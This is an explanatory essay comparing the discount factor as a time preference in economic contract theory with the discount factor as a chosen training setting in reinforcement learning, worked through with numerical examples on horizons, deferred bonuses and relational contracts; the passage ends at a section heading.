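# The discount factor as a preference in economics and as a training setting in reinforcement learning

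## What a discount factor is and where the two fields use it

A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of a payoff once for each period of delay. At 0.9, a payoff one period away counts for 90% of the same payoff today, and a payoff two periods away counts for 81%. Economists use it to describe how patient a person or firm is. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, use it in their training algorithms.

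Economics and reinforcement learning discount future payoffs with the same formula, but they use the discount factor differently. In economics, a manager's discount factor of 0.9 means that the manager values next year's money at 0.9 of this year's, a preference that an employer has to work around. In reinforcement learning, an engineer chooses the discount factor as a setting for training a program, and could choose a different one. A program trained with a discount factor of 0.9 may not itself weigh future payoffs at 0.9, so the shared formula doesn't show that the program is as patient as the manager.

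### The discounted sum and the effective horizon

Let $x_0$ be what the manager gets now, $x_1$ what she gets one period later, and so on, and let δ be her discount factor. The standard economic model, which follows from a short list of axioms about choice, values the whole stream at

$$x_0+\delta x_1+\delta^2 x_2+\cdots=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\delta^k x_k .$$

Put rewards in place of payoffs and γ in place of δ, and this is the discounted return of reinforcement learning. (Conventions differ by one step. In Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* the first reward arrives one step after the action and still has full weight, so a reward k steps ahead has weight $\gamma^{k-1}$.)

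Small differences in the discount factor have large effects over long delays. The table compares factors of 0.9 and 0.99. *What Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Tractography* (2023), a paper on programs that trace nerve fibres through brain scans, gives these as the two ends of the standard range in the field.

| Discount factor | Weight of a payoff 10 periods away | Weight of a payoff 100 periods away | 1/(1−γ) | Periods that hold half the total weight | Periods that hold 95% of it |
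|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 0.000027 | 10 | 6.6 | 29 |
| 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.366 | 100 | 69 | 299 |

At 0.9, a promise of $1,000 in a hundred periods is worth about 3 cents today. At 0.99 it is worth $366.

The column headed 1/(1−γ) gives the effective horizon, roughly the span over which discounted rewards still count for much. To derive it, suppose a reward of 1 arrives every period forever, and call the discounted sum S. The rewards after the first form the same stream starting one period later, so their discounted sum is γS. Therefore $S = 1 + \gamma S$, which gives $S = 1/(1-\gamma)$. With γ = 0.9, the endless stream is worth 10, the same as ten undiscounted rewards of 1.

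A share $\gamma^H$ of the total weight lies beyond the first H periods, and at the effective horizon H = 1/(1−γ) this share is still more than a third in both rows of the table. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) is therefore right to say that an agent neglects rewards "far beyond" its effective horizon. For a more precise figure, one can choose how much weight may lie beyond the horizon. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* uses half, which gives $\ln 2/\ln(1/\gamma)$. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) allows any tolerance η and defines the η-effective horizon as the smallest H for which the share of weight beyond H is at most η. The last column of the table uses η = 0.05. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the return is multiplied by 1−γ to keep it in the same range, then cutting off the sum at the η-effective horizon changes the return by at most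 η.

A discount factor can be interpreted only if the length of a period is known. A factor of 0.99 per day compounds to about 0.025 per year, which would make a manager extraordinarily impatient. In reinforcement learning, a step need not be a fixed length of time. It can be one move in a game or one adjustment of a motor. So a manager's 0.9 per year and a program's 0.9 per step could apply to very different lengths of time, even if both numbers described patience.

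### Principals, agents and contracts

The economic side of the comparison comes mostly from contract theory. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) sets out the basic model. A principal, such as an owner, wants something done, and an agent, such as a manager, chooses an action and bears its cost. The principal cannot see the action, only its outcome, which also depends partly on luck. A contract therefore sets a payment for each possible outcome.

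Contracts address moral hazard, which arises when two parties' interests conflict and one cannot fully observe what the other does. The Nobel Prize organisation's *Popular information* on the subject uses insurance as an example. People with full cover may become careless, and the insurer cannot observe every careless act. If either condition were missing, full insurance would do no harm.

In an example from Dütting and colleagues, an agent can do nothing, which costs nothing and leads to an outcome worth 0 to the principal. Moderate effort costs the agent 1 and leads to an outcome worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. High effort costs 2 and leads to the outcome worth 7 with probability 5/6 and the outcome worth 1 otherwise. A principal who sees the outcome worth 1 cannot tell whether the agent held back or had bad luck. Her best contract pays 3 for the outcome worth 7 and nothing for the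 others. The agent then expects to net 0.5 from either high effort (2.5 in pay minus a cost of 2) or moderate effort (1.5 minus 1). The model breaks ties in the principal's favour, so the agent chooses high effort and she keeps 3.5 on average. Economists call an action incentive compatible under a contract when no other action would leave the agent better off.

This example involves no time, so it has no discount factor. If the agent works now but is paid one period later, and his discount factor δ is 0.9, high effort is worth 0.9 × 2.5 − 2 = 0.25 to him and moderate effort is worth 0.9 × 1.5 − 1 = 0.35. He therefore chooses moderate effort, although the wording of the contract hasn't changed. To get high effort back, the principal has to raise the payment from 3 to 3/0.9, or about 3.33. She can change the amount and date of the payment, but not the agent's discount factor.

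### States, rewards and policies

Reinforcement learning also has an agent who acts, but the rest of its vocabulary is different. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives an example that makes sense in both fields. Each period, a maintenance manager sees whether a bus engine has low or high mileage, and either keeps it or replaces it. Keeping a low-mileage engine brings in 1, and the engine has an even chance of becoming a high-mileage one. Keeping a high-mileage engine brings in 0.2, and its mileage stays high. Replacing an engine costs 0.5 and guarantees a low-mileage engine next period.

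In reinforcement learning terms, the mileage is the state, keeping or replacing is the action, and the amounts 1, 0.2 and −0.5 are the rewards. The environment is everything outside the agent. A policy is a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does, and here it has two entries, one for each mileage. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow a decision, discounted or not.

Rawat solves the problem for a discount factor of 0.9. The best policy is to keep a low-mileage engine and replace a high-mileage one, which gives an expected return of 5.34 from a low-mileage engine. With a high-mileage engine, replacing it is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 5.34 = 4.31, while keeping it one more period and then replacing it is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 4.31 = 4.08.

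A lower factor reverses that ranking, since the cost of a new engine comes now and the benefit comes later. If the manager never replaces, a low-mileage engine is worth $0.8/(1-\gamma/2)$ more than a high-mileage one. Replacement gives up 0.7 today (the cost of 0.5 and the forgone 0.2) to gain γ times that difference, which is worthwhile only if γ is above 0.7/1.15, or about 0.61. Below that, the best policy is never to replace an engine. The discount factor helps determine the policy but does not appear in it. The same two entries, "keep at low mileage, replace at high", are the best policy for factors of 0.65, 0.9 and 0.99.

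Some tasks, such as a game or a trip through a maze, have a natural end, and researchers call one run from start to finish an episode. The designer can add up the rewards in an episode without discounting them. In a task with no end, that sum may be infinite, and a discount factor below 1 keeps the total finite. Often the designer can set up the same task either way. Sutton and Barto's example is a cart that has to keep a pole upright. In one version, the episode ends when the pole falls, and each step before then earns +1 with no discounting. Another version continues indefinitely, with discounting and a reward of −1 for each fall. In both versions, the policy that keeps the pole up longest gets the highest return.

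The choice of discount factor can also change what the program learns to do. Suppose a program gets +1 for leaving a maze and 0 at every other step. Without discounting, an exit on the tenth step and an exit on the thousandth both have a return of 1, so the training signal doesn't reward speed. With γ = 0.9, an exit on the tenth step has a return of 0.39, and an exit on the hundredth has a return of about 0.00003. The designer may have no view on how the program should value time, and may have picked 0.9 because it produces quick exits.

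Rawat also distinguishes training, when the algorithm adjusts the program's parameters based on the rewards, from deployment, when the operator freezes the parameters and runs the policy. The phases can overlap, as in a hotel revenue-management program Rawat describes, which kept updating its value estimates while in operation. When the phases are separate, the designer can train with one discount factor and score the finished policy with another, the evaluation discount, which is often 1.

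Several terms have different meanings in the two fields. In economics, an agent is a person or firm with preferences, while in reinforcement learning it is the learning algorithm. Reward is similar to utility, but the designer specifies the reward, whereas an economist has to infer a person's utility from choices. "Policy" in economics usually means a rule set by a government or regulator, such as a tax schedule.

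### Two letters for two ideas

From here on, δ is the preference discount, the discount factor that describes how an agent itself trades off present against future payoffs, and γ is the training discount, which a designer puts into a learning algorithm's return or update rule.

Published work does not follow this notation consistently. Many economists write β for the preference discount, as Rawat's table of equivalent symbols shows. The same table uses δ with a time subscript for the error in a value estimate after one step of learning. Dütting and colleagues use γ for a set of weights on actions. Sutton and Barto use γ in the sense above but call it the "discount rate", which economists normally use for the r in δ = 1/(1+r). This last difference can cause serious errors. A "discount rate" of 0.9 in Sutton and Barto's sense is a factor of 0.9, which corresponds to an economist's rate of about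 11% per period. An economist could misread it as a rate of 90%, which corresponds to a factor of about 0.53.

Rawat describes the difference that the letters mark. In economics the discount factor is a structural parameter, a fact about preferences that the analyst assumes or estimates. In reinforcement learning it is often a tuning parameter that the user chooses, partly because a value below 1 helps the algorithm settle on one answer. *What Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Tractography* searched over a grid of settings to choose it, and the selected value was between 0.5 and 0.85 for most of the programs.

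Some reinforcement learning researchers describe γ as more than a training setting. François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define a decision problem by five components: the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, the rewards and γ. Under that definition, changing γ changes the problem. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* describes γ first as a time preference and later as a hyperparameter (a setting of the training procedure). Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, objects that nobody had shown a fixed discount factor to be suitable for general use, for instance as a model of human preferences.

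The difference matters in practice when a trained program is the agent in a contract. Dütting and colleagues include this case among their applications, with the example of a brand that might pay an AI agent for the results of the marketing content it writes rather than for the amount of text. If the results come in over many months, whoever draws up the contract needs a value for δ. The developer can supply γ, but using it as δ is sound only if the trained policy has acquired the discount used in training.

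## Patience as a given trait in economic theory

When an economist gives a manager a δ of 0.9, the number describes her patience, which her employer has to take as given. The economists who built this model claimed much less for it. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) traces the study of patience back to the Scottish economist John Rae. In 1834 Rae explained saving by several motives: the wish to leave something to others, self-restraint, the uncertainty of life and the appeal of immediate pleasures. He thought that sailors and soldiers spent freely because their work was dangerous. A century later, Paul Samuelson's model combined all of these motives into a single number.

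### Samuelson's model and its purpose

Samuelson's 1937 model values a stream of payments at

$$u(x_0)+\delta u(x_1)+\delta^2 u(x_2)+\cdots$$

Here u(x), the utility of receiving x in a given period, need not rise in proportion to x. He wrote it in continuous time, but the idea is the same.

He was mainly trying to measure utility, as Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues. What a person buys shows which of two baskets of goods she prefers, but not by how much. Samuelson imagined giving her a sum of money, letting whatever she hadn't spent earn interest at a rate r, and watching how she spread her spending over time. If she maximises the sum above, her spending satisfies

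$$u'(x_k)=\frac{\lambda}{[\delta(1+r)]^k},$$

where u′ is the extra utility from one more dollar and λ is a constant. Someone who knows δ and r can then work out the shape of u from her spending. To find δ, the experimenter looks for the interest rate at which she spends the same amount in every period. The left side is then constant, so δ(1+r) must equal 1. A person who spends evenly at 5% interest has a δ of 1/1.05, or about 0.952.

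Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a sum, and he disavowed any connection between this kind of utility and welfare. A δ of 0.9 therefore doesn't imply that the manager makes the calculation, or that her well-being next year matters less than her well-being today. Frederick and colleagues write that economists nevertheless adopted the model almost at once, to describe behaviour and to evaluate public policy. They attribute its success largely to its simplicity and its resemblance to the formula for compound interest.

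### Koopmans's axioms

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that certain conditions on how a person ranks infinite consumption programmes imply impatience for broad classes of programmes. The result depends mainly on two of these conditions.

The first condition rules out complementarity between periods, so how a person ranks her options for some periods can't depend on what she gets in the others. Frederick and colleagues give the example of choosing between an Italian and a Thai restaurant. Under this condition, having eaten Italian food last night can't affect tonight's choice. Koopmans himself didn't consider the condition very realistic.

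The second condition is stationarity. If two programmes have the same first period, the person must rank them as she would if that period were deleted and everything after it came one period sooner. For example, suppose one job pays 50 this year, then 60, then 40, and another pays 50, then 40, then 70. If she prefers the second job, she must also prefer 40 now and 70 next year to 60 now and 40 next year. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* states the condition formally.

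These conditions lead to a constant δ. Let $u_k(x)$ be the utility that x adds when it arrives k periods from now. A strong form of the first condition lets us write the value of a programme as a sum, $u_0(x_0)+u_1(x_1)+u_2(x_2)+\cdots$. If two programmes share their first period, the person ranks them by $u_1(x_1)+u_2(x_2)+\cdots$. If that period is deleted and the rest moved one period earlier, she ranks them by $u_0(x_1)+u_1(x_2)+\cdots$. Stationarity requires the two rankings to agree for every such pair of programmes, which is possible only if one sum is a multiple of the other, apart from added constants. So $u_{k+1}=\delta u_k$ with the same δ for every k, which gives $u_k=\delta^k u_0$. δ must be positive because more is better later as well as now, and it must be below 1 if endless programmes are to have finite values.

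A weaker form of the first condition leads to recursive utility. The value of a programme then depends on today's utility and the value of everything after it, but the weight on the future can vary with how good that future is. In their survey of these models, Becker and Boyd write that the additive sum has dominated research because it simplifies the mathematics, while its economic plausibility was "pushed aside".

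Stationarity concerns choices made at a single moment, so it leaves open whether δ will be the same next year. Suppose a manager with a δ of 0.95 plans to wait for $110 in two years rather than take $100 in one. A year later her δ has fallen to 0.85, so the $110 is worth $93.50 to her and she takes the $100. She changed her mind even though she discounted every period of delay by the same factor on each occasion. Economists who treat δ as fixed assume that it is the same for every delay and at every date.

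### A trait or a summary of choices

δ may be a trait in the manager's head that helps cause her choices, or it may only summarise them. In the second case, she chooses as if she were maximising a sum with δ = 0.9, whatever she is thinking. Fievet points out that Samuelson left this open. Koopmans's result fits the as-if reading more naturally, because it derives δ from a ranking of programmes.

Frederick and colleagues distinguish time preference, a preference for having utility sooner, from time discounting, which covers any reason to care less about a later consequence. Suppose a manager weights next year's utility at 0.95 of this year's, and also believes that her firm has a 5% chance each year of going bankrupt and never paying her. A bonus due in k years then has a weight of $0.95^k\times0.95^k$, or about $0.90^k$. Her time preference is 0.95, but a discount factor estimated from her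 choices about the firm's promises would be about 0.90. The firm can't change her time preference, but it could raise the estimate by putting the bonus in an account that its creditors can't touch.

A person's preferences may also be consistent with more than one discount factor. Fievet discusses a 1982 result by Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein, which shows that many discount rates can represent the same preferences over dated outcomes. Suppose a person values a single payment of x dollars in t years at $\delta^t u(x)$. Squaring that value gives $(\delta^2)^t u(x)^2$, which ranks every payment in the same order. So a person with δ = 0.9 and utility x makes the same choices between single payments as a person with δ = 0.81 and utility x². The two can still choose differently between streams of several payments, since the square of a sum differs from the sum of the squares. Even so, the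 meaning of δ depends on the utility function the economist pairs with it.

The trait reading makes the stronger prediction that a person who is patient about money should be patient about other things. Frederick and colleagues observe that if she discounts different goods at different rates, an economist would have to speak of her "banana time preference" and her "vacation time preference". *Measuring time and risk preferences* found that measures of discounting and of attitudes to risk correlated well with people's own reports of their financial decisions but were largely uncorrelated with their decisions in other important areas. This weakens the case for a general trait of patience, but it matters much less for a contract, which needs a δ only for choices about pay.

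### The spread of estimates and present bias

Even for money, researchers haven't agreed on a typical discount factor. Frederick and colleagues compiled 42 studies published between 1978 and 2002, and the implied annual discount rates ran from −6% to infinity, equivalent to discount factors from 1.06 down to 0. The range didn't narrow as researchers developed more methods. The studies of how people trade off years of life all gave rates of 17% or less, while one study of cash rewards delayed by 3 to 29 days gave rates of at least 3,678%.

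Some of this spread arises because δ is hard to isolate, since people may also be thinking about inflation, interest rates or the chance of not being paid. But a single group's answers can be just as hard to fit with one number. Frederick and colleagues describe an experiment by Richard Thaler in which people stated how much they would need at a later date to make up for not receiving $15 now.

| Delay | Median amount judged equal to $15 now | Annual discount factor that fits |
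|---|---|---|
| One month | $20 | 0.03 |
| One year | $50 | 0.30 |
| Ten years | $100 | 0.83 |

No constant δ fits all three rows if utility is proportional to money. The direction of discounting can also reverse. Most people in a study by George Loewenstein and Nachum Sicherman preferred a wage that rose from $23,000 to $27,000 over one that fell from $27,000 to $23,000. They kept that preference after the researchers explained that the falling wage would let them consume more in every period if they saved suitably. A person with a δ below 1 should want the larger payments first. Frederick and colleagues doubt that this preference was a mistake, and suggest that the participants may not have trusted themselves to save.

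The best-documented departure from a constant δ is present bias, an extra weight on whatever is available immediately. Economists usually model it with a second parameter, β, between 0 and 1. A payoff now has a weight of 1, and a payoff k periods away has a weight of

$$\beta\delta^k \quad (k\geq 1).$$

The step from now to the next period therefore costs a factor of βδ, and each later step costs only δ.

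Frederick and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. With a single daily discount factor and utility proportional to money, the first choice requires δ to be below 100/110, or about 0.909, and the second requires it to be above that value. With β = 0.8 and a daily δ of 0.999, both choices are consistent. The $110 tomorrow is worth $87.91, less than the $100 now. Seen from today, the $110 in 31 days is worth $85.31 and the $100 in 30 days is worth $77.63. If her β and δ stay the same, on day 30 she will take the $100 she had planned to turn down.

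A person who foresees this has a reason to restrict her own future choices. Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) models a consumer who can do so by holding an asset that she must decide to sell one period before she gets the money. The model predicts that her consumption will track her income, because she keeps much of her wealth in a form she can't spend immediately. Frederick and colleagues also report an experiment by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch in which executive-education students at MIT had to write three papers. Students in one group could set their own deadlines, with a penalty of 1% for each day late. They could have made all three papers due at the end of the semester, but many chose earlier dates.

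In many experiments on present bias, people make the near and the distant choice in the same sitting. The results therefore show a failure of stationarity, but not that anyone changes her mind as time passes. Daniel Read measured discounting over two years and over each of the three eight-month intervals within them. The rates for the three intervals were about equal, which is not what present bias predicts, yet together they implied more discounting than people applied to the two years as a whole. People may discount more when they consider a span of time in smaller pieces, which would explain some of the data without present bias. The deadlines are harder to explain this way, since the students gave up flexibility that a person with a constant δ would have kept.

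The β-δ model adds a parameter for present bias to the discount factor, but both are still given traits of the person. Whether they change over the years is a separate question.

### Stability from year to year

In *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, Meier and Sprenger report a two-year field study that measured the time preferences of around 1,400 people through choices with real money at stake. For the group as a whole, the pattern of choices and the estimated discount parameters didn't change.

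Individuals' discount factors were less stable. The World Bank's *How stable are time preferences*, a blog post on this research, reports a correlation of 0.4 between people's discount factors in one year and the next. About 43% of people switched from the earlier to the later payment at exactly the same point in both years, and for half of people, the monthly discount factors from the two years were within 0.025 of each other. A monthly difference of that size becomes large over a year, since a factor of 0.975 compounds to 0.74 and one of 0.95 compounds to 0.54.

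A correlation of 0.4 could mean that people's patience really changes, or that a short series of choices measures it badly. Meier and Sprenger checked tax records and found no link between the unstable answers and changes in income, unemployment or family composition. This makes measurement error more plausible, though patience could still have changed for reasons that tax records don't capture. *Measuring time and risk preferences*, which also checked the reliability of its tests, found the measured characteristics "remarkably stable". But Wiegand, in *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time*, measured the same people repeatedly and found systematic variation over fairly short periods. The World Bank post also describes less reassuring results from Dean and Sautmann, who used a panel of 1,017 households.

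Together, these studies support treating the average patience of a large workforce as stable for a year or two, but they give weaker support for assigning one manager a precise δ from a single test.

### Patience that can change

Some economists have made patience a result of the model rather than an input. Becker and Mulligan (1997) model a consumer who makes an effort to discount the future less. In a simplified two-period version, she spends s on this effort and maximises

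$$u(x_0-s)+\delta(s)\,u(x_1),$$

where δ(s) rises with s. Suppose the effort would raise her δ from 0.8 to 0.9 and cost her 3 units of utility today. If her future utility will be 50, the effort gains her 5 units and is worthwhile. If it will be 10, the effort gains only 1. People with better prospects therefore have more reason to become patient, and anything that makes the future less valuable, such as a high risk of death, weakens that reason. Becker and Mulligan apply the approach to wealth, mortality, addiction and uncertainty, and claim that most of the evidence they discuss on consumption, savings and inequality is consistent with it.

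The consumer's δ can change in their model, but the model still takes as given the function δ(s), which determines how much patience each level of effort produces. The standard model is the special case in which effort has no effect.

A classroom experiment in Istanbul gives more direct evidence that patience can change. Alan and Ertac (2018), in *Fostering Patience in the Classroom*, randomly assigned a curriculum that encouraged children to think ahead and imagine their future selves. The children's own teachers were trained to teach it. The sample was 73 third- and fourth-grade classes in 37 schools, according to *Teaching Patience in Classrooms for Improved Student Decision-Making and Behavior in Turkey*, a summary from J-PAL, a network that runs randomised trials of social programmes.

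The children who took the course made more patient choices in tasks with real rewards. The difference lasted almost three years and appeared across several measures of patience and in a second sample. The treated children were also less likely to get a low grade for behaviour, which teachers in these schools report at the end of each year.

On the as-if reading, this result shows that the course changed these children's δ, because a different δ just means different choices over time. On the trait reading, it's less clear what the course changed. It may have reduced the children's preference for having things sooner, or it may have helped them picture a later reward that they had undervalued. The second possibility fits the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk's 1889 argument that people neglect their future wants partly because they fail to imagine them.

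In either case, the trial gives an employer little reason to expect that an adult's δ will change much during an ordinary job, or that a firm could raise it as easily as it can raise a bonus. The subjects were young children, and the change came from a school curriculum.

### Where human patience comes from

Evolutionary accounts try to explain why people are as patient as they are. In *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994), Rogers assumed that human time preferences are in equilibrium, so that no mutation affecting them could spread. He considered a mother who can use a resource herself or pass it on to her daughter. Collins, in a piece also titled *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, explains that the comparison is between the mother at a given age, say 20, and the daughter at the same age. A daughter shares half of her mother's genes, so the resource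 is worth passing on only if it does the daughter twice as much good as it would do the mother. This implies a discount factor of one half per generation, which Rogers converts to an interest rate of about 2% a year.

Robson and Szentes (2008), in *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, accept his basic insight that a utility function can be derived from evolution but reject his 2% figure. The function he used doesn't produce behaviour that is in evolutionary equilibrium, and the kind of transfer his calculation relies on need not occur.

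Evolutionary estimates of the discount rate also fit poorly with measured behaviour. Collins notes in *Impatience and aggregate risk* that these estimates tend to be near 2% a year, because they depend on population growth and death rates that were both low for most of human history, while people discount at 10% a year or more. Risks that strike a whole population at once may explain part of the gap. Suppose everyone survives in nine years out of ten, and half the population dies in the tenth. Average mortality is 5% a year, but a lineage grows by multiplication, so halving once a decade shrinks it at a continuous rate of ln(2)/10, or 6.9% a year. A lineage that delays reproduction is exposed to that higher rate, so selection favours more impatience than average mortality would suggest.

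These theories also predict that a person's patience changes over decades. Rogers expected young adults to discount the future more than older adults do. *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers* concludes that discount rates are probably U-shaped across ages, with the highest rates among the young and the old.

### Fixed for the length of a contract

A fixed δ is therefore a modelling assumption, and how good it is depends on the length of the period studied. It is reasonable for a contract lasting a year or two, because the known influences on patience mostly act slowly and an employer has little control over them. It would be a poor assumption for a study of how children grow up or how a society gets richer.

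The assumption also doesn't have to hold exactly. In the earlier example, an agent who is paid one period late chooses high effort only if the payment for the good outcome is at least 3/δ. With δ = 0.9 that is 3.33, and if his δ falls to 0.85, he no longer chooses high effort for that payment. A principal who thinks the agent's δ is between 0.85 and 0.9 can offer 3.53, an extra 0.20, to get high effort anywhere in that range.

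## How contracts are built around the agent's patience

In that example, the principal paid more for high effort because of the delay and learned nothing by waiting. But employers often delay pay deliberately because some of what an employee does comes to light only later. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) describes division managers at the H.J. Heinz Company who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. The managers delivered steady growth by manipulating the dates of shipments and paying in advance for services they hadn't yet received. This is gaming, because they raised the measured result without doing what the company wanted the measure to track.

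### Deferred pay

Suppose a manager can gain g today by gaming. Her employer promises her a bonus B in n years, which she forfeits if the employer finds out before then. If discovery is certain, gaming gains her g and costs her a bonus that she values today at $\delta^n B$. She stays honest if

$$\delta^n B\geq g .$$

The table shows the smallest sufficient bonus when g is $10,000 and n is 5, and what that bonus costs an employer whose own discount factor is 0.95.

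| Manager's δ | Smallest bonus that deters gaming | Cost to the employer, valued today | Cost in excess of the bonus's value to the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | $12,900 | $10,000 | $0 |
| 0.9 | $16,900 | $13,100 | $3,100 |
| 0.7 | $59,500 | $46,000 | $36,000 |

In each row the manager values the bonus at $10,000 today, so she would accept a salary cut of up to that amount to get it. The last column shows what the bonus still costs the employer after a $10,000 cut. If gaming would do $20,000 of damage, the employer gains by paying $3,100 to deter the manager with a δ of 0.9. With the manager whose δ is 0.7, the employer is better off tolerating the gaming or finding another remedy.

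Errors about δ also compound over five years. In the earlier example, where the principal paid one period late, allowing for a δ of 0.85 instead of 0.9 added 6% to the payment. Here it adds 33%, raising the bonus from $16,900 to $22,500.

Under a clawback, the manager receives the bonus now and has to return it if the employer discovers the gaming. The condition for honesty is the same, because the loss still comes in five years. But an honest manager no longer has to wait for her money, so her impatience doesn't reduce its value to her. Collecting is difficult, because with a δ of 0.7 the employer must be able to recover $59,500 from someone who has probably spent much of it.

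An employer is rarely certain to discover past gaming, but waiting makes discovery more likely. Suppose the employer has a 30% chance each year of finding it, and let $p_n$ be the chance of discovery within n years. A manager who games now loses the bonus only with probability $p_n$, so the condition becomes $p_n\delta^n B\geq g$. The next table gives the cost of the smallest sufficient bonus, valued today, for an employer who can't offset it with a lower salary.

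| Years until payment | Chance of discovery by then | Cost if the manager's δ is 0.9 | Cost if the manager's δ is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | $35,200 | $45,200 |
| 2 | 51% | $21,800 | $36,100 |
| 3 | 66% | $17,900 | $38,000 |
| 6 | 88% | $15,700 | $70,800 |

It is cheapest to pay the more patient manager after six years and the less patient one after two. *Only Time Will Tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) solves the general problem. In its model, paying later lets the principal use more information about what the agent did, but it costs more because the agent is impatient and may need the money in the meantime. In the working-paper version, the best contract for an impatient agent who is indifferent to risk pays on at most two dates, and only for the best possible performance. An agent who dislikes risk is rewarded on more dates and for more levels of performance.

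This trade-off complicates regulation. After the financial crisis, regulators proposed requiring banks to defer bonuses and include clawback clauses. *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2014) models an employee who brings in business and checks its quality. The employer sees the new business at once but learns its quality only gradually. In this model, compulsory deferral can make the employee either more or less diligent about quality, depending on how important bringing in business is. Forced delay makes incentive pay more expensive, so an employer may offer less of it.

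### Deferral over a whole career

Edward Lazear's 1979 model of mandatory retirement applies the same idea to a whole career. A firm pays workers less than they produce when they are young and more when they are old. High pay later discourages shirking, because a worker who loses the job loses that pay. But the later pay also gives older workers a reason to stay after their work is worth less than their time, so the firm sets a retirement age in advance.

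Lazear later collected data on 244 of the largest American pension plans, which covered about 8 million workers. He found that employers were willing to give older workers larger pensions if they retired early, and inferred that these workers' wages exceeded what they produced. *A test of Lazear's mandatory retirement model* (Stern and Todd, 2000) found mixed evidence for the model in a survey of older men. Mandatory retirement and company pensions tended to occur together, as the model predicts, but the estimates rejected an important prediction about how mandatory retirement relates to early retirement.

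Kevin Lang objects to Lazear's conclusion that such contracts are efficient. A worker who accepts low pay early in return for high pay later is in effect posting a bond with the firm. Lang argues that if bonds were free, firms would never need to monitor workers for shirking. Since firms do monitor them, he concludes that bonds must be costly. The first row of the bonus table shows why free bonds would make monitoring unnecessary. When both parties have a δ of 0.95, deferral wastes nothing, so the employer could keep raising the bonus and cutting the salary to match, until even a tiny chance of discovery would deter gaming. One reason this doesn't work in practice is that workers are impatient, so every extra dollar of deferred pay costs the firm more than it is worth to the worker.

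### Relational contracts

So far, the bonus has been a promise that a court would enforce. Many employers also pay for things that a court couldn't verify, such as cooperation or good judgment. Baker and colleagues describe Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment, where half of a worker's pay in a typical year came from a bonus based on management's assessment of qualities like these. A promise to pay such a bonus is a relational contract, an agreement that no court enforces but both parties keep because they value the future of the relationship.

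To see how much patience this requires, let c be the agent's cost of effort and s the surplus the effort creates in each period, after subtracting c and what the two parties could earn apart. The principal gets π of this surplus and the agent gets the rest, u. In each period the agent works first, then the principal pays him a bonus b. If either breaks the agreement, they never deal with each other again.

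A gain of 1 in every period from the next one onwards is worth $\delta+\delta^2+\cdots=\delta/(1-\delta)$ today. The principal therefore pays the bonus if it is no larger than her share of the future:

$$b\leq\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,\pi .$$

The agent works if the effort costs no more than the bonus and his own share of the future together:

$$c\leq b+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,u .$$

Adding the two conditions removes b and leaves

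$$c\leq\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,s .$$

When this holds, the parties can always find a bonus that satisfies both conditions. Jonathan Levin's 2003 model of relational contracts contains a more general version of the result.

Suppose effort costs the agent 4 and produces something worth 5 to the principal, and neither party could earn anything elsewhere. The surplus is 1, so $\delta/(1-\delta)$ must be at least 4, which requires a δ of at least 0.8. At exactly 0.8, with the surplus split equally, each party's share of the future is worth 2. The agreement then works with a salary of 2.5 and a bonus of 2. A principal who withholds the bonus saves 2 and loses a future worth 2. An agent who shirks saves 4 and loses the bonus of 2 as well as a future worth 2. If δ were any lower, no bonus would keep both of them honest. (Economists use the same kind of calculation to find how patient firms must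 be to sustain a cartel.)

Both parties have the same δ in this formula, so we can't conclude that the agent is too impatient when an agreement fails at 0.75. The principal's temptation to keep the bonus also contributes to the failure.

Baker and colleagues go further and make the firm's patience the only one that matters. In their model, a worker's effort sets the probability of a success worth 1 to the firm, and the firm promises a bonus b for each success. The bonus comes at the end of the same period, so the worker's discount rate is "immaterial". The firm keeps its promise only if

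$$V(b)\geq rb,$$

where V(b) is its expected profit per period and r is its discount rate, related to the discount factor by δ = 1/(1+r). This is the principal's condition from above in different notation. In their numerical example, V(b) works out as b/6 − b²/12 − 0.02, where 0.02 is what the worker could earn elsewhere.

| Firm's discount rate | Firm's discount factor | Best bonus the worker can trust |
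|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.952 | 1, the full value of a success |
| 7% | 0.935 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0.909 | None |

Relatively small changes in the firm's patience determine whether the contract works. In this example, no bonus is credible once the rate exceeds about 8.5%.

The rate can also include the risk that the relationship ends. If the firm's own rate is 5% and the relationship has a 2% chance of ending after each period, the effective rate is 7.1% and the largest credible bonus is about 0.87. If that chance rises to 5%, the effective rate is 10.5% and the agreement collapses. A firm in danger of closing therefore has trouble making promises its workers will believe, even if its owners are patient.

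### Trust and imperfect measures

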